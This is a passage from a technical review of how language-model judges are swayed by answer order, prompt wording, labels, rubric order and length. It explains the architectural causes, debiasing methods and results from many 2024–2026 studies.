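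Order affects attention in two ways. The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so a judge can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the other way round. Position encodings adjust the attention weights according to where the tokens are. The most popular one, RoPE, rotates the numbers used to compute the weights by an angle proportional to each token's position, which makes the weight between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that the remaining operations handle each token separately and give the same result wherever it stands. So if each answer keeps its label when the order changes, the order can affect the verdict only through the mask and the encodings.

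A model needs information about order to interpret any sentence, so the order of the answers can affect its verdict. Whether it favours an answer for coming first depends on what its layers do with that information.

### Does the architecture favour early text?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the causal mask alone gives early tokens an advantage, which grows with the number of layers. For example, suppose a text has three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token consists of one third of each token. In the second layer it again averages all three, but token 2 is now half made of token 1, so token 1 counts both directly and through tokens 2 and 3.

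| Make-up of the third token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| After three layers, if each layer keeps 70% of the old representation | 28% | 20% | 51% |

With enough layers, the share of the first token approaches 100%. Position encodings work against this by favouring nearby text. For an encoding that penalises distance at a constant rate m, Wu and colleagues showed that the influence of a token x places back, after t layers, is proportional to

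C(t + x, x) × e^(−xm)

The binomial term C(t + x, x) counts the routes from one token to the other through the layers, and the exponential is the penalty for distance. Influence peaks at about x = t / (e^m − 1), so a stronger penalty moves the peak closer. With m = 0.5, the peak lies about 15 tokens back after 10 layers and 31 after 20.

They also trained small attention networks to find a matching item among eight. When the match appeared equally often in every position in the training data, deeper networks still did better on early items than on later ones, and position encodings reduced this advantage. In another experiment, the match was always the first or last item. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends over the middle, while a network with only the causal mask learned to favour just the beginning. Training data can thus create a position preference if the architecture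 allows it. The items were artificial vectors and the networks were tiny, so this supports Zheng and colleagues' suspicion about training data without confirming it for judges.

In real models, the first token doesn't end up with all the influence. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to residual connections, which add each layer's result to a token's old representation instead of replacing it. The last row of the table shows that, with these connections, the first and last tokens in the three-token example both outweigh the middle one. The researchers estimated the strength of these connections in ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and predicted how much each position in a text would influence the next word. They then measured the actual influence by calculating how strongly a tiny change to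 each token altered the model's prediction. The average error was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections.

This is good evidence about influence, but an answer with more influence does not necessarily win, because a conspicuous mistake in it would also carry more weight. Moreover, the earliest tokens in the MT-Bench template belong to the instructions, not to the first answer. An architecture that always favoured the same position could not explain why Gemma 3 prefers the first answer on WebGPT and the second on Winning Arguments. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and task performance to future research.

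### Processing the answers symmetrically

If the mask and the encodings are the only routes, closing both should make order irrelevant. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, tested this on Gemma 2B, a small open model, by fine-tuning several altered versions on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they obtained these results:

| Version | Average accuracy over all orders | Correct in every order |
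|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Without position encoding | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| Without causal mask on the prompt | 57.6% | 27.5% |
| Without either | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Set-LLM | 57.8% | 57.8% |

The model remained sensitive to order when only the causal mask or only the positional encoding was removed, so either one alone is enough to cause the sensitivity. Removing both eliminated it but also erased the order of the words within each sentence. Set-LLM preserves word order within each option but leaves the options unordered, by numbering every option's tokens from the same starting position and blocking attention between options. The result is provably the same for any arrangement of the options. In practice, Egressy and Stühmer had to run the model at 32-bit precision, because adding numbers in a different order produces different rounding errors, which accumulate from layer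 to layer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed the effect of answer order from language-model judges without retraining them. Their method, PINE, lets the two answers attend to each other in both directions and assigns them new positions. While the model processes an answer, it treats that answer as the last one. When it processes the text after the answers, including the verdict, it treats the answer that receives more attention as the nearer one. Neither rule depends on the original order, so swapping the answers cannot change the output. The judges compared pairs from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

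| Judge | Accuracy, better answer first | Accuracy, better answer second | Average of the two | With PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 29.5% | 76.6% | 53.1% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.5% | 66.3% | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.0% | 76.5% | 77.3% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 79.6% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 87.2% | 80.5% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 87.2% | 75.7% | 81.5% | 82.9% |

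PINE's design removes the gap between the orders, but it takes about twice as long to run. Its effect on accuracy is less clear than the paper suggests. On reasoning problems, the paper reports that Llama 3 8B gains 8.1 points, from 65.3% with randomly ordered answers to 73.4%. But a random order should give roughly the average of the two fixed orders, which was 73.2%. Compared with that average, the gain is only 0.2 points, although Llama 3 70B still gains about 3.5 points on the same comparison.

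The smallest Qwen 1.5 model in the table strongly favours the second answer, while the largest favours the first. Wu and colleagues' theory would predict this kind of shift, because larger models usually have more layers. But larger models also learn different things from their training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that causal attention biases models towards distant text and RoPE biases them towards nearby text, based on an experiment in which a model had to find the one useful document among twenty. Another of their experiments can serve as a partial test of this explanation for judging. They blocked attention between the two answers but kept the ordinary position encodings, which should leave a bias towards the second answer because it is nearer to the verdict. Llama 3 8B showed this bias, with 56.3% accuracy when the better answer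 came first and 65.8% when it came second. Qwen 1.5 7B showed the opposite, with 61.3% accuracy when the better answer came first and 52.2% when it came second. In both models, blocking attention between the answers made the difference between the orders much larger than in the unaltered version.

Blocking attention between the answers and giving them the same positions makes a judge's verdict independent of their order, but Llama 3 8B then scored only 61.7%, five points below PINE. Set-LLM blocks the same connections and loses no accuracy after fine-tuning, so the low score may come from giving the model a form of input it wasn't trained on, rather than from preventing it from reading each answer in light of the other. No experiment here compares the two designs on the same judging task. Neither design removes a preference for a label. If the judge has to reply "A" or "B", each letter must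 stay with its answer when the order changes, so a bias towards the letter A will still affect the verdict.

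## Do current models still change their verdict when answers are swapped?

Current models still change their verdicts when answers are swapped, but three studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how often. Soumik (2026), in a third paper titled *Judging the Judges*, found position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges and called it negligible. On Lech Mazur's benchmark, launched in April 2026, the median model changed its choice on 45% of the pairs it decided. Norman and colleagues reported in June that two judges in production use had position bias above 0.10, even though their verdicts hardly varied between repeated calls.

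| Study | Answer pairs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soumik | 50 pairs of identical answers | Share of verdicts for first place minus share for second place | 0.04 or less |
| Mazur | Lightly edited versions of the same story | Flip rate among pairs with a choice in both orders | Median 45% |
| Norman and colleagues | 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons | Distance of first place's win rate from 50% | 0.002 to 0.192 |
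| Norman and colleagues | The same | Flip rate, counting every changed verdict | 3.5% to 18.9% |

Most of the disagreement disappears once the pairs and the measures are taken into account.

### Identical answers

Soumik gave each judge 50 questions, each with two identical answers. The judge could reply A, B or tie, and a tie was the right verdict. A score of 0.04 means that the judge chose the first answer two more times than the second. The sample is small, so if a judge chooses the first answer twice and returns 48 ties, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of choosing the first answer runs from about 0.5% to 14%.

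This test catches a judge that favors one position strongly enough to choose it even when the two answers are identical. It misses a bias that acts only when the answers differ, because a judge that detects matching texts can return a tie. The logistic model predicts that position matters most when two answers are equally good, but it has no tie option.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports that the same control produced only ties with DeepSeek and Claude judges. But these judges' verdicts did depend on order when only one answer displayed citations. The paper concludes that the citations bring out the order effect. The control doesn't show that citations in particular are responsible. Another visible difference might have the same effect, since light edits to a story are enough to cause many flips on Mazur's benchmark.

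Soumik's data contain a better test. The five judges also compared 400 ordinary MT-Bench pairs, first in one order and then under a rule that shows the judge each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. A tie in the first order always stays a tie under this rule, so any additional ties must be wins that changed when the answers were swapped.

| Judge | Ties in one order | Ties after combining both orders | Wins that did not survive |
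|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 83 | 69 of 386 (18%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 67 | 53 of 386 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 131 | 33 of 302 (11%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 54 | 42 of 388 (11%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 51 | 34 of 383 (9%) |

(GPT-4o has no combined result for nine pairs, so its true figure could be slightly higher.)

Judges that almost never favored a position when comparing identical texts still changed 9–18% of their clear verdicts on real answers when the order was swapped. Some of these changes are random variation. Soumik distinguishes position bias from "position sensitivity", the tendency to reverse a verdict when the order changes, and calls only position bias negligible. The paper is from 2026, but its experiments ran between April and June 2025, so it describes models from 2024 and 2025.

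### Nearly identical stories

In Mazur's benchmark, at the other extreme, the judge reads two lightly edited versions of one story and picks one or declines to choose, then repeats the task with the order reversed. In a case about a midnight bakery, GPT-5.4 chose the version shown first both times. Mazur has explained that GPT-5.4 kept doing this in his everyday use of ChatGPT, and that he built the benchmark to shame the developers into fixing it. Because the benchmark is a stress test for a known fault, its flip rates shouldn't be taken as typical of all grading.

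The judges also rated the stories from 1 to 7, and a story scored 0.26 points higher on average when it came first. That difference would rarely put a bad story ahead of a good one, but it can easily change which of two versions scores higher when they differ by a few phrases.

By June 2026, the benchmark covered 36 models and 193 pairs. The median flip rate was 41.3%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random on every call. GPT-5.4 on its high reasoning setting had a flip rate of 66.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had one of 27.4%. The median was 45% in April, but the drop is evidence of progress only if both medians cover the same models.

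*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs account for most of the inconsistency in answer-swapping tests, and that a well-calibrated judge will often be inconsistent on them. Humans disagree about close pairs too. This is a fair defence of a judge with no consistent preference between two equally good texts, but not of one whose changed verdicts nearly all favour the answer in the same position.

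### Preference or instability?

The flip rate and the first-shown pick rate together are enough to tell. Solving the earlier formulas for F₁ and F₂, the shares of pairs on which first place and second place win both times, gives

F₁ = flip rate / 2 + (pick rate − 1/2)

F₂ = flip rate / 2 − (pick rate − 1/2)

In the June results, GPT-5.4 had a flip rate of 66.3% and chose the first story about 82% of the time. Half the flip rate is about 33%, and the pick rate is about 32 points above 50%. Adding the two gives an F₁ of about 65%, the share of pairs on which the judge chose whichever story came first in both orders. Subtracting them gives an F₂ of about 1%, the share on which it chose whichever came second. Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, had a flip rate of about 52% and a pick rate of about 57%, so its F₁ is about 33% and its F₂ about 19%. These values are approximate because the published pick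 rates include choices from pairs on which the judge declined to choose in the other order.

| Judge | First place both times | Second place both times | Same story both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | 65% | 1% | 34% |
| A coin that lands on "first" 82% of the time | 67% | 3% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| A coin that lands on "first" 57% of the time | 32% | 18% | 49% |

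Almost every flip by GPT-5.4 favours whichever story comes first. Qwen3.5-122B leans the same way, but most of its flips would cancel out in a win rate. The coins in the table ignore the stories, and Qwen3.5-122B's results are almost the same as its coin's. It may have chosen at random, or it may have a fixed verdict for each pair in a given order, favouring the first story on some pairs and the second on others. Repeated calls in the same order would distinguish the two explanations.

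### Ordinary benchmark pairs

Norman and colleagues ran a much larger study that includes repeated calls, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature zero. They repeated the judgments three to five times in each order for 17 of the judges, and the table shows seven of them. Repeat reliability is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two sets of verdicts.

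| Judge | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.946 | 4.1% | 8.5% | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.44 | 0.58 |
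| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.41 | 0.29 |

With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 had a flip rate of 11.4% on MT-Bench in the study by Norman and colleagues, and 57.4%, five times as high, on the edited stories in Mazur's benchmark. The most likely main cause is the difference in the pairs being judged. Many MT-Bench pairs are easy to tell apart because the answers come from models of very unequal strength. The two tests also used different templates and treated ties differently, which may explain part of the gap.

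The median flip rate rises from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, which is harder, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 flip less often on JudgeBench. Each JudgeBench pair has one correct answer and one wrong answer. The two are far apart for a judge that can work out the solution, but may seem equally plausible to one that can't. In the logistic model, flipping depends on βΔ, the gap between the answers as the judge perceives it. This gap is large for the best judges of 2026 and very small for Llama 3.3 70B.

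The kappas fit this account. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88, and the judges with the highest kappas change their verdicts least often. This is partly automatic, because a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges fall between 0.38 and 0.51, so the benchmark barely separates them. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. The 2023 figures for GPT-4 convert to a kappa of about 0.49, so the best new judges appear hardly better on MT-Bench than GPT-4 did.

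Norman and colleagues stress that simple agreement with humans on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because with a one-in-three chance of agreeing, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but the paper reports 0.48. The rest probably comes from ties, since the agreement figures leave out every comparison that the human raters called a tie and the kappas seem to include them. Kappa is still the better measure, but "85% agreement" overstates these judges' reliability partly because it excludes cases where a tie was the right answer.

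### What does a bias of 0.10 mean?

The two judges with high repeat reliability and position bias above 0.10 are Qwen 3 8B, at 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.125. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) cites these results and Soumik's 0.04 as the two ends of a range, but Soumik's figure is on a different scale. Soumik subtracts the second answer's share of the verdicts from the first answer's, while Norman and colleagues measure how far the first answer's share is from one half. Without ties, a judge that picks the first answer 60% of the time scores 0.20 on Soumik's scale and 0.10 on Norman and colleagues' scale. Soumik's 0.04 would become 0.02 on the latter, which makes the gap between the two studies wider than the published figures suggest.

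The larger figures also have a problem. The earlier formulas imply that if the pick rate and flip rate come from the same verdicts, with ties left out, the pick rate can't be further from 50% than half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B has a flip rate of 18.9% on MT-Bench, so its position bias could be at most 0.095, but the paper gives twice that. Nine of the 17 judges with both figures exceed their limit.

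Ties could explain this as well. If a judge is unaffected by order and calls 20% of comparisons a tie, each position wins 40% of all comparisons. With ties included in the denominator, that win rate is 0.10 below one half even though the judge has no position bias. The paper's formula doesn't specify how to treat ties. The two figures may also come from separate runs, since the study measured position bias and flip rates under different protocols.

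The warning that judges can be reliable but biased holds without these numbers. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it repeated the same comparison, but swapping the answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench, far more than random variation could explain.

### Instability behind ties

A judge can also get a low flip rate by declining to choose. On Mazur's benchmark in April, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, at 20%, but that rate covers only the 55% of pairs on which it made a choice in both orders. It flipped on 11% of all pairs, picked the same story twice on 44%, and declined to choose at least once on the other 45%. If it declined both times, its verdict was stable and quite possibly right, but if it declined only once, the order (or chance) changed the verdict and the flip rate doesn't count it. Mazur considered the results for DeepSeek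 V3.2 and ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro the cleanest because they combined low flip rates with more decisions.

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gives an extreme example from a related task. Its models answer questions from BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, by choosing an option or abstaining, rather than grading answers. A model called Jev almost always abstains and has a flip rate of about 1%. Laya, which almost never abstains, flips on 22–33% of questions, and 88% of its flips go from one named social group to the other. Jev looks more consistent on flip rate alone, but it rarely makes a choice that could flip.

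The number of ties also depends on the prompt. With a minimal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 called 98 of Soumik's 400 MT-Bench pairs a tie. When the prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, it called only 14 a tie. A flip rate that ignores ties would therefore cover quite different sets of pairs under the two prompts, so it isn't very informative without the share of pairs for which the judge picked a winner in both orders.

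A finer scale can show a bias that never changes the winner. *The Format is the Filter* uses five verdicts, from +2 (the answer in first place is much better) to −2 (the answer in second place is much better). Let m₁ be the verdict when the candidate's answer comes first and m₂ the verdict when it comes second. Then

preference for the candidate = (m₁ − m₂) / 2

preference for first place = (m₁ + m₂) / 2

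If a judge rates the candidate slightly better when it comes first (+1) and much better when it comes second (−2), it favours the candidate by 1.5 steps on average and has a half-step bias towards second place. A flip rate would not show this bias, because the same answer won both times. In 500 comparisons per judge, a DeepSeek and a Qwen model had a slight bias towards second place, but their verdicts still reflected differences in quality. The verdicts of the third judge, Nemotron, depended mainly on a bias towards first place. The method assumes that all steps on the scale are the same size, which is a rough assumption.

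### The same judge on different tasks

You can't infer much about the direction of a model's bias on one task from its flip rate on another. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three judges compare texts from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries. Among the cases that the study classed as biased, which exclude ties, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever text came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, favouring the second position 68 times and the first 38 times.

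Norman and colleagues found that the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. The two studies used different templates and different texts, and either difference could have caused the preference for second place. The MT-Bench result gave no reason to expect that preference when the model compared summaries.

### Does reasoning help?

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. Longer reasoning might make a judge less sensitive to answer order. Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning models would have a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. They had suppressed or tightly limited the models' reasoning to keep the judges comparable, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning helps.

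*Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, from the documentation for pairwiseLLM, a software package for comparing pieces of writing, gives a more direct comparison. In an experiment archived in December 2025, each judge compared all 190 possible pairs of 20 short texts of increasing quality, in both orders. Ties were not allowed, so F₁ and F₂ follow exactly from the published rates. The table gives the number of pairs for the first of five prompt templates.

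| Judge | Reasoning | Same text wins both times | First place wins both times | Second place wins both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 170 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | On | 177 | 6 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 168 | 14 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 172 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 168 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 168 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-5.1 | Off | 176 | 2 | 12 |
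| GPT-5.1 | On | 163 | 0 | 27 |

Reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly more consistent, did not change the consistency of Claude Opus 4.5, and made GPT-5.1 less consistent. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 favoured the answer in second place in all 27 of its inconsistent pairs. The differences are small, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the Claude models ran at temperature 0 without reasoning and at temperature 1 with it. The higher temperature adds random variation, which makes the improvement in two of them a little more impressive.

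In other tests, models flipped more often when they reasoned. GPT-5.4 flipped on 57.4% of the edited stories without reasoning and on 66.3% with reasoning set to high. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, a model with 9 billion parameters flipped on 40–67% of BBQ questions with reasoning, depending on the category, and on 18–27% without it. The paper attributes the instability to the reasoning process. Part of the difference could be random variation, because a long chain of reasoning can differ from one call to the next. These results give no reason to assume that a judge is safe from order effects because it reasons first.

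### Judges released since the spring

*Tampered ML* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Each judge had to choose between the original design of a machine-learning study and a version in which the researchers had planted a flaw. The judges often chose the sound design when the two were shown in one order and the flawed design when the order was reversed.

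These pairs have a right answer, and the judges could often explain it. For the order in which a judge chose correctly, another model checked whether its explanation identified the planted flaw. Among the more capable judges, it did so in more than 86% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 92%, although it had one of the most visible order effects in the study. (The checker was Claude Opus 4.7, so this is itself a model's judgment.)

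This is hard to explain with a simple bonus for one position. The logistic model assumes that a judge perceives the same difference in quality in both orders. A judge that identifies a flaw in one order but prefers the flawed design in the other may have missed the flaw the second time. If so, order affects what the judge finds in the answers as well as how it weighs them.

When the original design came second, the Claude Opus models and GPT-5.5 also tended to write longer chains of reasoning and report lower confidence. Their reasoning was longer even when their reported confidence stayed the same. The effect was much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini reported high confidence on every item, so users could not rely on its stated confidence to identify verdicts that depended on order.

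## Which other irrelevant changes alter a grade?

Pointwise grading avoids the effect of answer order, but the evaluator still has to choose the wording and order of the instruction, the scale and often a list of criteria. The answer's length, layout, tone and citations depend on the candidate model. An evaluator can use the same template for every candidate, although a different one might have suited some of them better. Length and layout differ between candidates, so a judge that rewards long answers or a particular layout favours the models that happen to write that way.

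### Rewording the instruction

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that ask for the same decision in different words. In one pair, the questions are "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and both call for a yes or a no. The text being judged stays the same. Each judge also receives each wording twice, which provides a baseline for random variation. The measure is

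ΔJSS = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between repeats of the same wording

| Task | Format | Possible verdicts | Average ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | Pointwise | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Truth of a statement | Pointwise | Yes or no | −0.057 |
| Better of two answers | Pairwise | A or B | −0.045 |
| More relevant of two passages | Pairwise | A or B | −0.034 |

Rewording the instruction lowered agreement on coherence scores by 18 percentage points. Both pointwise tasks lost more agreement than the pairwise ones, but the tasks differ in too many ways to conclude that the format was the cause. Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, because a small shift in the judge's assessment can move an answer from 3 to 4. Most disagreements were by one point on the scale, and when the researchers merged the scores into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1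 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 percentage points.

Models from the same company tend to share training data and methods, so the 25 judges provide fewer than 25 independent results. After accounting for this, the researchers could establish a loss of more than 2 points, their threshold for practical importance, only for coherence and truth. Losses also varied widely between judges. Llama 3 8B lost 33 points on coherence, while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6. The study included no OpenAI models.

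ΔJSS is closely related to the corrected flip rate from the swap test. If p_k and q_k are the probabilities of verdict k under the two wordings, its expected value is

−½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

averaged over the items. With two possible verdicts, this is the earlier (p₁ − p₂)² with a minus sign. It has the same weakness, because it understates the effect of wording on a judge whose verdicts are partly random. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that operates a model and in this case sent it 50 items at a time. On coherence, the model's agreement with itself on repeats fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The apparent cost of rewording therefore shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, although the judge had become less reliable. The averages in the table leave out any judge that agreed with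 itself on fewer than 90% of repeats.

The main uncertainty is whether the paired instructions mean the same thing, because no independent person or model checked the 40 pairs. The instructions within a pair differ by up to 3.7 school grades in reading difficulty, and they place the text being judged at different points. Some of the measured loss could therefore be a reasonable response to a slightly different question.

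An earlier version of the benchmark, which the researchers withdrew after review, had worse problems. Its pairwise items always showed the correct answer first, so a judge that always replied "A" appeared accurate and perfectly consistent. One template also reversed the meaning of the answers, which made consistent judges look inconsistent. Soumik still cites that version's finding that eight of nine judges always chose A. In the new version, which shows every pair in both orders, the median judge chose A about 52% of the time on passages and 50% on answers.

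### Labels and scales

The labels on the answers also affect which one a judge prefers. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, describes tests by the Collective Intelligence Project on about a dozen models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Eight models chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time on average. Small changes to the labels or phrasing, such as writing "(A)" and "(B)", could move that preference by 5 to 10 points. Labels with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced it by 4 to 7 points. If that reduction applies to the 61%, then between a third and two thirds of the excess over 50% came from the labels (λ in the earlier formula). The post gives only summary figures, so the precision of these estimates is unclear.

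Changing a rating scale from numbers to letters can change a score by more than a whole level. For the same item, Padolsey obtained an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale from A to E. He suggests that models associate high numbers with good quality, as in star ratings, and so give them less often when a high number means something bad. But A stood for the most sexist content on the letter scale, so a preference for the letter A or for the first level listed could also have raised the score.

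Adding levels makes a scale more informative but harder to apply. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short answers to science questions. With two labels, correct and incorrect, it matched the human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. With five labels, the match fell to 57% and kappa to 0.34. More labels make lucky matches rarer, but kappa corrects for chance agreement. The decline can't all be attributed to the scale's format, because the five-label task also requires harder distinctions, such as telling an irrelevant answer from a contradictory one.

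### The order of the rubric

Many pointwise templates describe each score in a list, from "Score 1" to "Score 5". Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that choosing a score from such a list is like answering a multiple-choice question. A judge may therefore prefer a score because of its place in the list.

A judge may often pick the last score because of this preference or because the answers deserve it, since the last score is normally the highest. Xu and colleagues separate these explanations with balanced permutations. They grade each answer ten times, using five orders that rotate the list of scores forwards (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five that rotate it backwards (5-4-3-2-1, 4-3-2-1-5 and so on). Every score appears twice in every place, so a judge that gives an answer a 4 regardless of order will pick each place twice in ten calls.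 Without position bias, each place should therefore receive 20% of the choices, however good the answers are. The table shows the results for summaries of news articles.

| Judge | Chooses the score listed first | Chooses the score listed last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
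| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last nearly three times as often as the one listed first, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to favor the first. If these preferences hold when scores are listed from lowest to highest, as is usual, they would raise Gemma's grades and lower GPT-OSS-20B's.

Xu and colleagues also estimated the size of the preference with a multi-option version of the logistic model. In this model, a score's appeal is the sum of three terms: how well its description fits the answer, the judge's general tendency to give that score, and a bonus for its position in the list. The standard deviation of the position bonus was 0.72 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B. A position whose bonus is one standard deviation above average therefore multiplies a score's odds by about 2.1 (e^0.72) for Gemma, but only by about 1.2 for GPT-OSS-120B. Raising the temperature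 left the bias about the same. Writing the descriptions as continuous prose instead of a list increased it, so the list layout isn't the cause.

Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt in two ways: by their average scores across the ten balanced orders, and by their average scores across ten repeats of the usual order. The top answer changed on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. They attribute this to the order of the rubric, but ties probably account for part of it. At temperature zero, ten repeats in the same order give nearly the same whole number each time, so two answers can easily share the top score. Averages over ten different orders produce fractions, which break such ties. This would help explain why the top answer changed on 21–38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any place.

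Changing the number of scores didn't eliminate the bias. In five of the six judges, it was weakest with three or five scores and strongest with two or nine. Reducing five levels to two made verdicts more stable in *JudgeSense*, but there Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the scores after the judge had given them. Xu and colleagues instead gave the judge a list with only two descriptions. A middling answer may fit neither description, in which case position has more influence on the score.

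When a template asks for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria for stories (six criteria) and news summaries (four). In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on where the criterion appeared. The gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and was 0.80 at most. Padolsey found a smaller effect, with clarity scores about 3.5% lower when clarity came last. In one of his tests, a model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when clarity was the only criterion, but 4 when it scored other criteria as well. One likely reason is that the judge writes its scores one after another, so the earlier scores are part of the text it uses to produce the later ones.

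All six judges in the rubric study were open models with at most 120 billion parameters, so its percentages may not apply to the leading commercial judges. Users of those judges still need to test the order of a rubric, because the size and direction of the bias both varied between the judges studied.

### Length

Length was one of the first features that researchers suspected of misleading judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They asked GPT-4 to reword each list without adding information, then put the new list before the old one, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%). Preferring the padded answer is a clear case of verbosity bias because the repetition adds nothing, but the three judges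 are now obsolete.

Soumik ran a subtler test on five newer judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs, each with a short answer and a longer one that elaborated without adding facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. As a control, Soumik also made 25 pairs in which the longer answer really is better, by cutting thorough answers to about 40% of their length.

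| Judge | Length bias, minimal prompt | Length bias, step-by-step prompt | Prefers the complete answer to the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

(The control results are for the minimal prompt.)

Soumik concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length, while GPT-4o and Claude are more sensitive to quality, but the evidence for this division is weak. Claude's −0.12 is a difference of six verdicts, which could easily be chance unless most of its other verdicts were ties. When the prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis, both GPT-4o and Claude preferred the longer answer, so the direction of their bias depended on the prompt template. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly expanded answer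 was also shorter than the original. Soumik scored every verdict by actual length, so in those pairs a preference for the longer answer was a preference for the original rather than for padding.

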